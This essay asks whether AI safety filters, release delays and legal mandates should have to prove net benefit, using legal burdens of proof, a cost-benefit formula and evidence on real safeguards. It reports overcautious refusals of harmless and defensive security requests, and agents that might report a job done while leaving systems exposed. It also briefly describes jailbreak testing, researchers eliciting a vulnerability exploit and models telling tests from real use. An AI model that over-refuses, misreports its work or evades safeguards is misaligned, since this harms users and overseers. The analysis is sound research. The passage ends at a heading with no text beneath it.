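# Should AI Safety Interventions Have to Show Net Benefit?

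## What it means to ask a safety intervention to prove itself

An AI safety intervention is anything people do to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence causes or might cause. Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, build filters around them and sometimes hold a new model back. Legislatures and government agencies make rules that developers have to follow. All of these measures have drawbacks. A filter meant to block requests for help with bioweapons may also block a patient's request for help reading a lab result, and delaying a new model postpones its benefits as well as its harms.

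Arguments about proof in AI safety are mostly about the AI systems. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Such tests provide evidence about the model. People less often ask for evidence that a safety intervention, such as a filter, a delay or a law, has a net benefit, meaning that it prevents more harm than it causes, costs included, compared with what would have happened without it.

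### Three kinds of intervention

A technical safeguard is a measure in or around the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests on dangerous subjects. If a classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explained that it blocked almost all biology questions at launch, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon, and in biology, dangerous and useful requests can look alike. For example, the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, started by isolating toxic components of snake venom. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and reported that biology questions now set it off about 85% less often. The classifier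 still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists can't yet use the model for research.

A developer's policy changes what the company does without changing the model. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that in November 2026 Amodei put off the start of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

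A mandate is an intervention that the law requires. It can be as slight as a chatbot's reminder to its user that it isn't a person, or as drastic as the export controls that the US government placed on Fable 5 and a sister model, Mythos 5, on June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

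### What lawyers mean by a burden of proof

The phrase "burden of proof" comes from the courts, where it has long covered two duties. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor distinguished them in her US Supreme Court opinion in *Schaffer v. Weast* (O'Connor, 2005). The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion determines which side loses if the evidence is closely balanced.

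The case shows that the second duty can decide the outcome. Brian Schaffer had learning disabilities, and his parents wanted their Maryland school district to pay for a private school. An administrative judge heard three days of evidence, called it close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. At the Supreme Court, O'Connor put the burden back on the parents, because whoever seeks to change the status quo normally loses if they fail to prove their case. She added that a school district seeking a change would carry the same burden.

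Every burden of persuasion has a default, the outcome that stands when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann compared the law to a binary system. A court cannot find that something might have happened. If the judge remains in doubt, the party with the burden loses and the court treats the fact as not having happened.

Somebody has to choose the default, and the choice can be a matter of policy. For years the US Labor Department applied a "true doubt" rule to claims for work-related illness and injury, including miners' claims for black lung disease. As O'Connor described it in an earlier opinion, *Director v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994), the claimant won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. The department had in effect decided that employers should pay when the evidence didn't settle a claim. The Supreme Court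 struck the rule down because it conflicted with the Administrative Procedure Act, but left open whether such a rule might be a good idea where no statute forbids it.

With an AI safeguard, it can be hard even to identify the default. Suppose Anthropic had needed to prove the net benefit of its biology filter before launch, and had failed. The default could be to release Fable 5 without a filter, or not to release it at all. Anthropic said that without the broad filter, it would have held the model back for weeks or months while it built a better filter. A person who says "no filter without proof" may have either of these nearly opposite outcomes in mind.

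### Who must prove it, and how much

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden of proof. American law has three main standards, which Chief Justice Warren Burger set out in *Addington v. Texas* (Burger, 1979). Courts decide ordinary disputes over money on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt. An intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, applies to weightier civil matters such as fraud or deportation.

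Courts avoid putting numbers on these phrases, but some legal theorists assign them probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* roughly translates the balance of probabilities as a probability above 0.5, clear and convincing evidence as about 0.75 to 0.8, and proof beyond reasonable doubt as above 0.95.

In the Schaffer case, the result flipped when the burden of proof moved. Changing the standard of proof can also flip the result, even when the burden stays on the same side, as happened in *In re Winship* (Brennan, 1970). New York accused a 12-year-old boy of stealing $112 from a woman's pocketbook, and he faced up to six years in a training school. The family court judge found against him on the balance of probabilities, but conceded that the proof might not have been enough to remove reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court ruled that the state had to prove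 its case beyond a reasonable doubt.

"Who must prove it?" and "how much proof?" are separate questions, but the answer to one affects how much the other matters. Suppose that, on the available evidence, a filter has a 70% chance of doing more good than harm. If the standard is the balance of probabilities, the filter stays whoever has the burden, because its supporters can show that it is probably beneficial and its critics can't show the reverse. If the standard is 95%, the filter is removed when supporters have the burden and stays when critics have it. Critics with the burden couldn't remove it even if its chance of doing more good than harm were only 10%, because they could then reach no more than 90%. Under the milder standard the burden decides only ties, and O'Connor thought that very few court cases were ties. Under the stricter one it decides every case where the chance of net benefit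 is between 5% and 95%. So when people argue about who should have to prove that a safeguard works without mentioning a standard, it is unclear how much their disagreement affects the outcome.

### Two ways to be wrong

The right standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In his concurring opinion in *Winship*, Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that a court can only form a belief about what probably happened, so it will sometimes wrongly find against a defendant and sometimes wrongly find for one. A higher standard makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Harlan thought the two were about equally bad in a suit over money, so the balance of probabilities is enough there, but that in a criminal trial it is far worse to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one.

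A developer or government can make the same two mistakes with safety interventions, adopting one that does more harm than good or rejecting one that would have done good. Suppose ten proposed filters each have a 70% chance of doing more good than harm. If supporters must show that a filter is more likely than not to help, all ten go ahead, and about three can be expected to do net harm. If they must show a 95% chance that it helps, all ten are rejected, probably including about seven that would have done good. With the same evidence, a rule-maker can make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other, so reducing both requires better evidence.

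How much of one to accept for the sake of the other depends on what each costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy derives the threshold for a criminal trial from the relative costs of a false conviction and a false acquittal, and the same reasoning carries over to safeguards. Let *p* be the probability that an intervention does more good than harm, *A* the cost of adopting one that turns out harmful, and *R* the cost of rejecting one that would have been beneficial. Adoption has the lower expected cost when

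*p* / (1 − *p*) > *A* / *R*.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p* has to exceed 0.5. If wrongly rejecting the measure would be nine times as bad as wrongly adopting it, *p* only has to exceed 0.1. If wrongly adopting it would be nine times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, *p* has to exceed 0.9.

Much of the disagreement over AI safeguards can be described as disagreement about that ratio. Anthropic accepted many blocked questions because it thought that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, which implies a very large *R*. A clinician who loses a useful tool may put *A* higher than the company does. We can't use the formula to determine who is right, because nobody has measured *R* or *A* well. The formula also covers only a single yes-or-no decision, while developers can adopt a measure temporarily or choose a narrower one.

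The possibility of correcting a mistake later is a reason to ask for less proof at the start. *Addington* is unusually close to the AI case because it concerned a safety intervention. Texas wanted to confine a man indefinitely in a mental hospital, partly to protect others. Burger held that the state had to justify the confinement by more than the balance of probabilities, since the man stood to lose far more from a mistake than the state did. But he declined to require the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Doctors and family would keep watching the patient, so a mistake could be noticed and corrected. Psychiatric predictions are also so uncertain that the criminal standard might block treatment for people who badly needed it.

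Both reasons have counterparts in AI. Anthropic narrowed its biology filter within about two months of launch, which is some evidence that developers can correct an overcautious safeguard. And a claim that a filter will prevent an attack is a prediction about what unknown people would do without it, which is at least as hard to establish as a psychiatrist's prediction about one patient. But a filter's errors may be harder to notice, because a confined patient has doctors whose job includes catching mistakes, while a user blocked by a filter may just leave.

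### Weak, middle and strong versions of the demand

"Safeguards should have to prove themselves" can mean at least three things.

The weak form of the demand is only that people evaluate safeguards and consider their drawbacks as well as their successes. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a paper on the use of AI in scholarly peer review, argues that an evaluation should cover not only how well a safeguard detects or blocks its target, but also the errors it introduces, who bears them, the human work of checking its output, and how behavior changes in response. Sophisticated users may learn to get around a control while its mistakes still affect ordinary users. The weak form is good advice, but it imposes no burden of proof, because nothing happens to a safeguard that nobody evaluates.

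The middle form requires whoever adopts a safeguard to publish the evidence for it and a plan to collect more. This resembles the burden of production. A developer with little evidence could still go ahead if it disclosed how little it had, but it could not go ahead without publishing anything. This requirement is attractive because it gives developers a reason to gather data. Courts in adversarial systems don't investigate for themselves, and *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, an economic analysis, treats the burden mainly as a way to divide the work of presenting evidence.

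Some outside reviewers already press developers for something close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' safety plans, gave one framework 50% for its evidence that safeguards against misaligned AI would be enough. The reviewers commended the company for describing tests of how well its safeguards work, but marked it down because the tests were only "potential" and the descriptions too general. They were judging whether the safeguards would keep the risk low enough. A filter that blocked every question about biology might do very well on that criterion and still do more harm than good.

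The strong form is a burden of persuasion, under which no safeguard may be adopted without prior proof of net benefit. How demanding this is depends on the standard of proof. A developer with a sensible argument and some test data might be able to show net benefit on the balance of probabilities. Hardly any safeguard could be proven beneficial beyond reasonable doubt, because so little can be known in advance about attacks that haven't happened. Proof may also come too late. A study of whether a six-week pause in training does any good would probably take longer than six weeks, and if training has to continue in the meantime, requiring prior proof rules out the pause before anyone knows whether it would help.

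### Who might carry the burden

The developer is the obvious candidate to bear the burden of proof, since it builds most technical safeguards and holds most of the data. Anthropic can count how often its classifier fires and on what, while outsiders know only what it chooses to publish. Courts have sometimes been reluctant to make people prove facts that only their opponents know, and O'Connor called this the Schaffers' most plausible argument. She rejected it because the law already gave parents access to the school's records and a right to an independent evaluation. Her reasoning suggests that AI developers could instead be required to open their data, with the burden of proof staying on critics.

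The burden of proof for a mandate could fall on the legislature or agency that imposes it, because that body is changing the status quo. But it may not see the effects well, since the companies that comply have the records. The downsides may also fall on others. When the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic's customers lost access.

The burden of proof could also fall on an advocate, such as a campaign group that wants a new safeguard or researchers who want an old one removed. Under the ordinary legal rule, each would have to prove their case because each wants a change. The rule therefore favors whoever acts first. Before a developer installs a filter, its supporters have to show that it would help. Once it is installed, its critics have to show that it does harm, even if the evidence hasn't changed.

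## How to count the benefits and harms of a safeguard

Supporters and critics of a safeguard can't settle who has to prove what until they agree on what they would be proving. For a filter on an AI model, we can write net benefit as

Net benefit = *B* × (1 − *d*) × *H* − *F* × *c* − *K* − *N*.

*B* is the number of misuses that the filter blocks. *d* is the displacement rate, the share of those misuses that happen anyway because the attacker succeeds with another tool. *H* is the average harm that a blocked misuse would have done. The harm prevented is therefore *B* × (1 − *d*) × *H*. *F* is the number of false refusals, and *c* is the average loss to the person refused. *K* is the running cost of the filter, such as computing power and staff to review flagged requests. *N* is the expected harm from any new risks that the filter creates.

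Each term covers only what the filter changes. *B* leaves out requests that the model would have refused without a filter, and attackers who would have failed even with the model's help. *F* likewise leaves out harmless requests that the model would have refused anyway. In one test in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a model with an added instruction that primed it to refuse failed to answer 39 of 100 harmless prompts. The same model refused 8 with no safeguard, so the instruction accounts for about 31 false refusals. The harm from each false refusal, *c*, also depends on what the person does next. Someone who gets the answer from another chatbot a minute later has lost very little, so displacement reduces both the harm from false refusals and the usefulness of the filter.

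### A worked example

In this invented example, a model receives 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them malicious, and each malicious request leads to one misuse if the model answers it. A filter blocks 95 of the malicious requests. It also blocks 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false refusals. About 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate, even though it catches 95% of attacks and allows 99% of legitimate requests, because attacks are so rare.

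Suppose 60% of the blocked attackers succeed elsewhere. The filter then prevents 38 misuses. If each false refusal costs $20, the total is about $200,000. If we ignore running costs and new risks, the filter breaks even when each prevented misuse would have caused about $5,260 of harm. If 95% of the blocked attackers succeed elsewhere, the filter prevents fewer than five misuses, and the break-even figure rises to about $42,000.

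Now suppose a typical misuse is a small fraud that does $1,000 of harm. The filter is then a net loss at either displacement rate. But if each misuse also has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a catastrophe that does $10 billion of harm, the expected harm of every misuse rises by $10,000.

| | 60% displaced | 95% displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Misuses prevented | 38 | 4.75 |
| Harm per misuse needed to break even | about $5,260 | about $42,000 |
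| Net benefit at $1,000 of harm per misuse | −$162,000 | −$195,000 |
| Net benefit with the chance of catastrophe added | +$218,000 | −$148,000 |

Counting the chance of catastrophe makes the filter pass at 60% displacement, but it still fails at 95%. If an ordinary misuse did $35,000 of harm, the filter would pass at 60% even without counting that chance, and the extra $10,000 would make it pass at 95% too.

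The result also depends heavily on how many requests are malicious. With 10 malicious requests in the million instead of 100, the break-even figure at 60% displacement is ten times as high, about $52,600. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found a similar dependence with real data. It examined how merely attaching an image can make AI models refuse more requests, and calculated how many times worse a harmful answer would have to be than a false refusal for the extra caution to do more good than harm. The answer varied by a factor of 2.4 depending on the model, and by a factor of 100 depending on the assumed share of malicious requests, which the study couldn't measure.

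### Compared with what?

The example assumes that without the filter, the company would release the same model unfiltered. That may not be true, as with Fable 5's biology filter, where the alternative was a delayed release. Compared with no release, the filter in the example doesn't prevent any misuse. It lets five attackers through, two of whom would not have succeeded elsewhere. The filter's harm is the misuse by those two, and its benefit is that the model can answer 989,901 legitimate requests.

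The same problem comes up in research on chatbots. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin describes a trial in which people who used a therapy chatbot called Therabot improved more than people on a waiting list for it. But being on a waiting list may make people feel worse, and the chatbot might have seemed less effective compared with a human therapist. Tappin argues that no comparison is intrinsically correct, but that researchers who want to learn how a technology affects society should compare it with what people would otherwise have done. For a safeguard, that includes what the developer, users and attackers would have done without it.

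These alternatives change over time. If another company releases an unfiltered model next year, blocked attackers can switch to it. Whittington recommends, in a comment on US guidance for analyzing regulations, that analysts routinely use several baselines that change over time, partly because an analyst who uses only one can choose it to get a particular answer.

### Where blocked attackers go

A displacement rate averages over very different people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the choice between restricting a powerful AI model and releasing it for anyone to download. A state agency or an organized criminal group can steal a restricted model, train a copy on its outputs or use a rival foreign model, but an opportunist mostly can't. Restriction may therefore stop the opportunist but only delay the criminal group, and it also delays defenders, such as the volunteers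 who maintain widely used software.

In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so the share still without one after *t* years is *e*^(−λ*t*). The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, about 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. After two years, about 15% and 25% would. These rates are assumptions, and Commey doesn't conclude that open release is better, because each of the four release policies in the model comes out best under some assumptions. But a displacement rate means little without a time period. A filter that stops most attackers this month may stop few of them over two years, although the delay can still be valuable if defenders use it.

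The mix of attackers matters most when the main worry is catastrophe. At 60% displacement, the filter in the example was worth having only because of the chance of a $10 billion harm. Suppose only well-resourced attackers could cause such a harm, and 95% of them would succeed elsewhere. The filter still prevents 38 misuses, but nearly all of them are small frauds. The expected catastrophic harm it prevents drops from $380,000 to $47,500, so the filter is again a net loss, of about $114,000. If the most likely source of catastrophe is instead an amateur who can't get help anywhere else, the average displacement rate understates the filter's value.

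### Risks that a safeguard creates

The term *N* in the formula comes from the study of risk-risk trade-offs, in which a measure that reduces one risk increases another. In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) collected case studies of such trade-offs in health and environmental policy. In their terms, the target risk is the risk a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any risk it increases. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) lists "countervailing risks" among the names for harms that a regulation causes beyond its obvious costs.

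Airbags are a good example because officials counted both the lives they saved and the people they killed. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) cites government figures showing that driver-side airbags in the US had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Both had a net benefit, but passenger-side airbags killed one child for about every five people they saved. Less powerful airbags would kill fewer children but save fewer adults. A "smart" airbag could save more children and more adults.

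AI developers have the same two options. They can make a filter less sensitive, which reduces false refusals but lets more attacks through, or they can build one that is better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests. Anthropic's retrained biology classifier is an example of the second only if it still catches about as many dangerous requests as the old one.

With some AI filters, the countervailing risk is of the same kind as the target risk. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) gave three 2024 models requests that students had written while defending computer systems in a sanctioned contest. The models refused some of them, most often when a student wanted help making a system harder to attack. A filter against hacking could therefore make some systems easier to hack. Campbell and colleagues worry most about AI agents that do defensive work on their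 own. A person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent might leave the system exposed and report that the job is done. The refusals alone don't show how many extra break-ins would follow, which is the number needed for *N*.

Wiener cautions that people exaggerate some of these trade-offs. Workers who clean up toxic waste sites do risk injury, but they would run some risk in any other job, so only the difference counts against the cleanup. He also thought it almost certain that three decades of risk regulation had done more good than harm. According to Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of Graham and Wiener's book, some environmentalists distrusted the whole approach and thought that putting risk analysis at the center of the EPA's work was hampering protection. Wiener's answer is that regulators should look for side effects only as long as the benefit of avoiding mistakes outweighs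 the effort and delay of the analysis.

### When protection makes people less careful

A safeguard can also lose some of its benefit because people respond to it by taking more risks. Economists call this offsetting behavior, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman. In the 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that drivers took more risks because crashes had become less dangerous to them, and he found no overall fall in deaths. According to Robertson (1977), in *A Critical Analysis of Peltzman's "The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation"*, Peltzman claimed that the rules saved people inside cars but that more people outside them were killed.

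Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and Offsetting Behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the protection from the devices appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. The best support for a complete offset comes from Formula One racing, where *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. But racing drivers are unusual in having an obvious reason to turn extra safety into extra speed.

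The argument has lasted partly because the data were crude. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting, but had used aggregate figures, which can't show whether the people in the safer cars were the ones driving worse. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called his own 1975 study "primitive" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He maintains that his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the effect. That seems fair, but net benefit depends on that size. A seat belt rule is still well worth having if worse driving cancels 10% of its safety gain, but if it cancels the whole gain, only the rule's costs remain.

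With AI, both users and developers could respond this way. People might check a chatbot's answers less carefully if they know it has safety filters. A developer with a good filter may release a model it would otherwise have withheld, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. That may well be a sensible use of the extra safety, but anyone who credits the filter with making the model safer should also count the risk from releasing it sooner.

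### Whose costs and whose benefits

The formula adds up gains and losses no matter who they fall on. In the example, 9,999 refusals cost $20 each, while the people who escape harm may never have used the model at all. That trade-off may seem acceptable if the refusals fall on 9,999 different people. If they all fall on the same 100 toxicologists, each loses about $2,000. The total is the same in both cases, so an evaluation that reports only the total would not show the difference.

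The choice of measure can also favor some people over others. Economists often value a thing by what people would pay for it. By that measure, refusing a rich investor's tax question could count as a greater harm than refusing a poor tenant's question about eviction. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, makes a similar point about wheelchair users. If they would pay only $200 a year for access to public bathrooms, that amount may be a poor measure of how much access would improve their lives.

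A developer's count of benefits and harms will also differ from society's. In Commey's model, a company weighs its profit against only the share of harm it bears. A company that loses customers through false refusals and bears none of the harm from misuse will filter too little. If the press blames it for every misuse and nobody notices the false refusals, it will filter too much. In either case, what is best for the company is weak evidence of net benefit.

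### Harms that resist pricing

Some harms don't fit the formula easily. If a chatbot refuses to talk with a teenager about being gay but will talk about being straight, the unequal treatment does more harm than the lost information. A system that scans private conversations for threats takes away some of people's privacy even if it never blocks a message.

Governments have the same difficulty. In 2014 the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new cars even though, on most assumptions, the costs it could price exceeded the benefits it could price by at least $200 million. Sunstein writes that one of its reasons was that the standard value of a life leaves out the anguish of a parent who backs over their own child.

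Sunstein prefers to handle such cases with break-even analysis, which means calculating how large the unpriced benefit would have to be to justify the cost, then considering whether it is plausibly that large. The US Justice Department did this for a rule that gave wheelchair users more space in public toilets. In rooms with outward-opening doors, the rule cost about $32.6 million a year more than its priced benefits, and people with disabilities would use the rooms about 677 million times a year. So the rule was worthwhile if safety, independence and freedom from humiliation were worth just under 5 cents a use. Officials could decide that these benefits were worth more than that without knowing their exact value. In rooms with inward-opening doors, which were fewer and cost more to alter, the break-even value was about $2.20 a use.

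The method is less convincing when the benefits and harms are closer in size. *Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014) examines rules against prison rape, for which officials put the harm of a forcible rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000. Such figures imply that a person would accept an extra 1% chance of rape each year for a raise of about $4,000, an estimate Farber sees no reason to trust.

Another view is that some rights shouldn't be traded off at all. Sunstein accepts that this may be right for torture, but thinks ordinary regulation can't avoid trade-offs. The two views can be combined for AI safeguards. A legislature could forbid filters that treat users differently by religion, whatever their net benefit, and still use net benefit to choose among the remaining filters.

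### When one tiny probability decides the verdict

At 60% displacement, including a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe changed the result from a loss of $162,000 to a gain of $218,000, but in real life that probability would be a guess.

It also complicates the idea of proving net benefit. A filter that prevents 38 misuses has only about a 38-in-a-million chance of preventing the catastrophe, and otherwise it loses $162,000. It will almost certainly do more harm than good, so its supporters could not show that it would probably do more good. Yet it is worth having on average, as fire insurance can be for someone whose house never burns down. The rule for weighing the two kinds of mistake favors the filter. Wrongly adopting it costs about $162,000 and wrongly rejecting it costs about $10 billion, so the chance that it does good has to exceed only about 16 in a million. For safeguards against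 rare disasters, then, a standard of proof makes sense only if it applies to the expected net benefit rather than the most likely outcome.

Break-even analysis helps here because it doesn't require guessing the probability of catastrophe first. At 60% displacement, the filter breaks even if the chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 2.3 million per misuse. At 95%, the break-even chance is about 1 in 243,000. At either rate, someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 should want the filter, and someone who thinks it is 1 in a billion should reject it. Only people whose estimates lie between the two break-even figures need to know the displacement rate to decide.

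Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations from 2009 to 2012, thinks the method works best when officials can put limits on the unknown quantity. If a financial crisis would cost $1 trillion and a rule to prevent one costs $5 billion, the rule has to cut the chance of a crisis by at least half a percentage point. Officials who are confident it would cut the chance by more than that can go ahead. If they can't set any limits, they can compare the benefit with something that already has an official value, or at least state the conditions under which the rule would be worthwhile. Federal guidance from 2003, back in force since the government rescinded a 2023 revision, recommends the same kind of analysis. But agencies often don't follow the guidance, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration*.

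Farber doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk can set reliable limits on it. He points out that agencies failed to foresee a massive blowout on a deep-water oil rig and a tsunami that led to a nuclear meltdown. He also expects both supporters and opponents of a regulation to find limits that suit them. Both objections apply to AI, where there is even less experience to draw on. Break-even analysis can show how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify a safeguard, but deciding whether it is that likely requires separate evidence.

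A safeguard may also lower the risk of one catastrophe while raising the risk of another. *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* considers a program that could prevent an asteroid collision but might make nuclear war more likely. A biology filter could similarly block research that would have stopped a pandemic. Suppose each false refusal has a one-in-100-million chance of allowing a $10 billion harm. That adds $100 to the cost of every refusal, or about $1 million in total, and the filter then does more harm than good even at 60% displacement. Leaving aside the everyday harms, the filter breaks even at 60% displacement only if a misuse is about 263 times as likely to cause a catastrophe as a false refusal is to allow one. At 95% displacement, the ratio has to be about 2,100.

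## What has been measured about AI safeguards

Working out the net benefit of a real filter requires knowing how much misuse it stops, how much of that misuse happens anyway, how much harm the misuse would have done, and what legitimate users lose because of the filter. Developers and researchers have good data on only part of this. They often test whether a safeguard can withstand attack, and they sometimes count its false refusals. Outcome evidence, meaning evidence about actual harm rather than test scores, is much scarcer.

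### Are capabilities tested more than safeguards?

Some AI developers publish more about their models' capabilities than about their safeguards, and others do the reverse. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) compared what companies had published about seven AI systems. A pre-mitigation test measures what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, and a post-mitigation test measures how it behaves with them in place. OpenAI had published both for o1, Anthropic only pre-mitigation results for Claude 3.5, and Google only post-mitigation results for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek had published no safety tests of R1.

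Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1 each answered 70–75% of questions correctly on a test of hazardous chemistry. When the researchers turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A capability test alone would have made the two models look equally dangerous, and although both models are old now, that is still a reason to run both kinds of test. The comparison between the models is only a rough guide to what their safeguards did, though, because the researchers had no access to either model without its safeguards.

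*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety plans of 12 companies. No company scored above 25% for proof that its safeguards against misuse meet its own thresholds, and only two scored at least 25% for having outsiders check. None set a clear numerical target for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attackers. The companies were also vague about capabilities. Eight scored 10% or less for quantifying the capabilities that would trigger extra precautions, and many used phrases like "meaningful uplift" without defining them. The reviewers scored written commitments, so a low score doesn't mean that a company ran no tests.

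People who demand evidence about safeguards mostly want evidence that they are strong enough. Some researchers measure the opposite error, where safeguards block users' harmless requests. Campbell and colleagues list three earlier sets of tests that count such refusals, one of them specific to cybersecurity.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns outcomes. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective interventions if they act too early and leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. They also note that criminals do use AI for scams and blackmail, but that systematic data on how often this happens and how much harm results are limited. Without such data, nobody can tell whether a safeguard has made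 the harm less common.

Pre-release tests are also becoming less reliable, according to Bengio and colleagues, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Developers sometimes adopt safeguards because the tests are inconclusive. In 2025, several companies did so after testing couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. That may have been the right decision, but it means the companies have no measured harm against which to check the safeguards' effect.

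### What experts expect to work

Where outcome data are missing, researchers can ask experts for their opinions. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that AI developers could take. The experts rated whether each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Depending on the risk, 70–91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would work, 62–87% agreed that outside audits before release would, and 51–84% agreed that filtering a model's inputs and outputs would. At least 91% thought each of the measures was technically feasible.

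These percentages show how many experts agree that a measure reduces a risk, not how much they expect it to reduce the risk. If 84% agree that filtering reduces a risk, they might all expect the reduction to be small. The survey also assumed that the law would require the measures, that companies would carry them out well and that competent regulators would oversee them, which sets aside many of the ways a measure can fail in practice. And because the ratings covered risk reduction and not downsides, an expert could agree that filters reduce the risk of attacks on power grids and still think that they do more harm than good.

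The results also depend on which experts were asked. About 80% worked in academia or for nonprofits and only 7.9% in industry, where people would have more experience running such measures. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of industry experts and call for empirical evidence on whether the measures work. The experts were mostly predicting effects that nobody had observed, though a survey like this is a sensible way to decide which measures to test first.

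### Anthropic's figures on misuse

Anthropic has published several figures on its classifiers, which illustrate what a developer can and can't measure. For an early version, Anthropic ran automated tests of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards by prompting it in unusual ways. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. This is a good comparison because only the safeguard changed. But the attempts were part of a test, so the result doesn't measure how many real attackers there were, or how many of them went on to succeed with another tool.

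Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, in tests where nobody tried to evade the classifiers. In over 1,000 hours of outside testing, nobody found a general way around the safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief trial. These results are impressive evidence of the safeguards' strength, but they don't include an estimate of how many attacks the safeguards prevented.

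A later episode shows that a high blocking rate can be misleading. The US government imposed its export controls in June after learning that Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. In response, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but admitted that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

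The new classifier probably didn't hinder attackers. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including one from another American company and one from a Chinese company, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the flaw was minor. If the results are right, though, nearly all blocked attackers would get the same help from another model, so the classifier would prevent almost no harm while adding false refusals. It may still have been worthwhile if it helped persuade the government to lift the controls and let everyone use Fable 5 again.

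A safeguard can also detect misuse after it happens. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding, partly to help human reviewers decide what to look at first. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it considered high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the classifier is also an AI system, the 78% doesn't account for misuse that both systems overlook. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. This is closer to evidence about outcomes because it concerns what real users did, but it doesn't show how much harm the discovery prevented.

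### Anthropic's figures on false refusals

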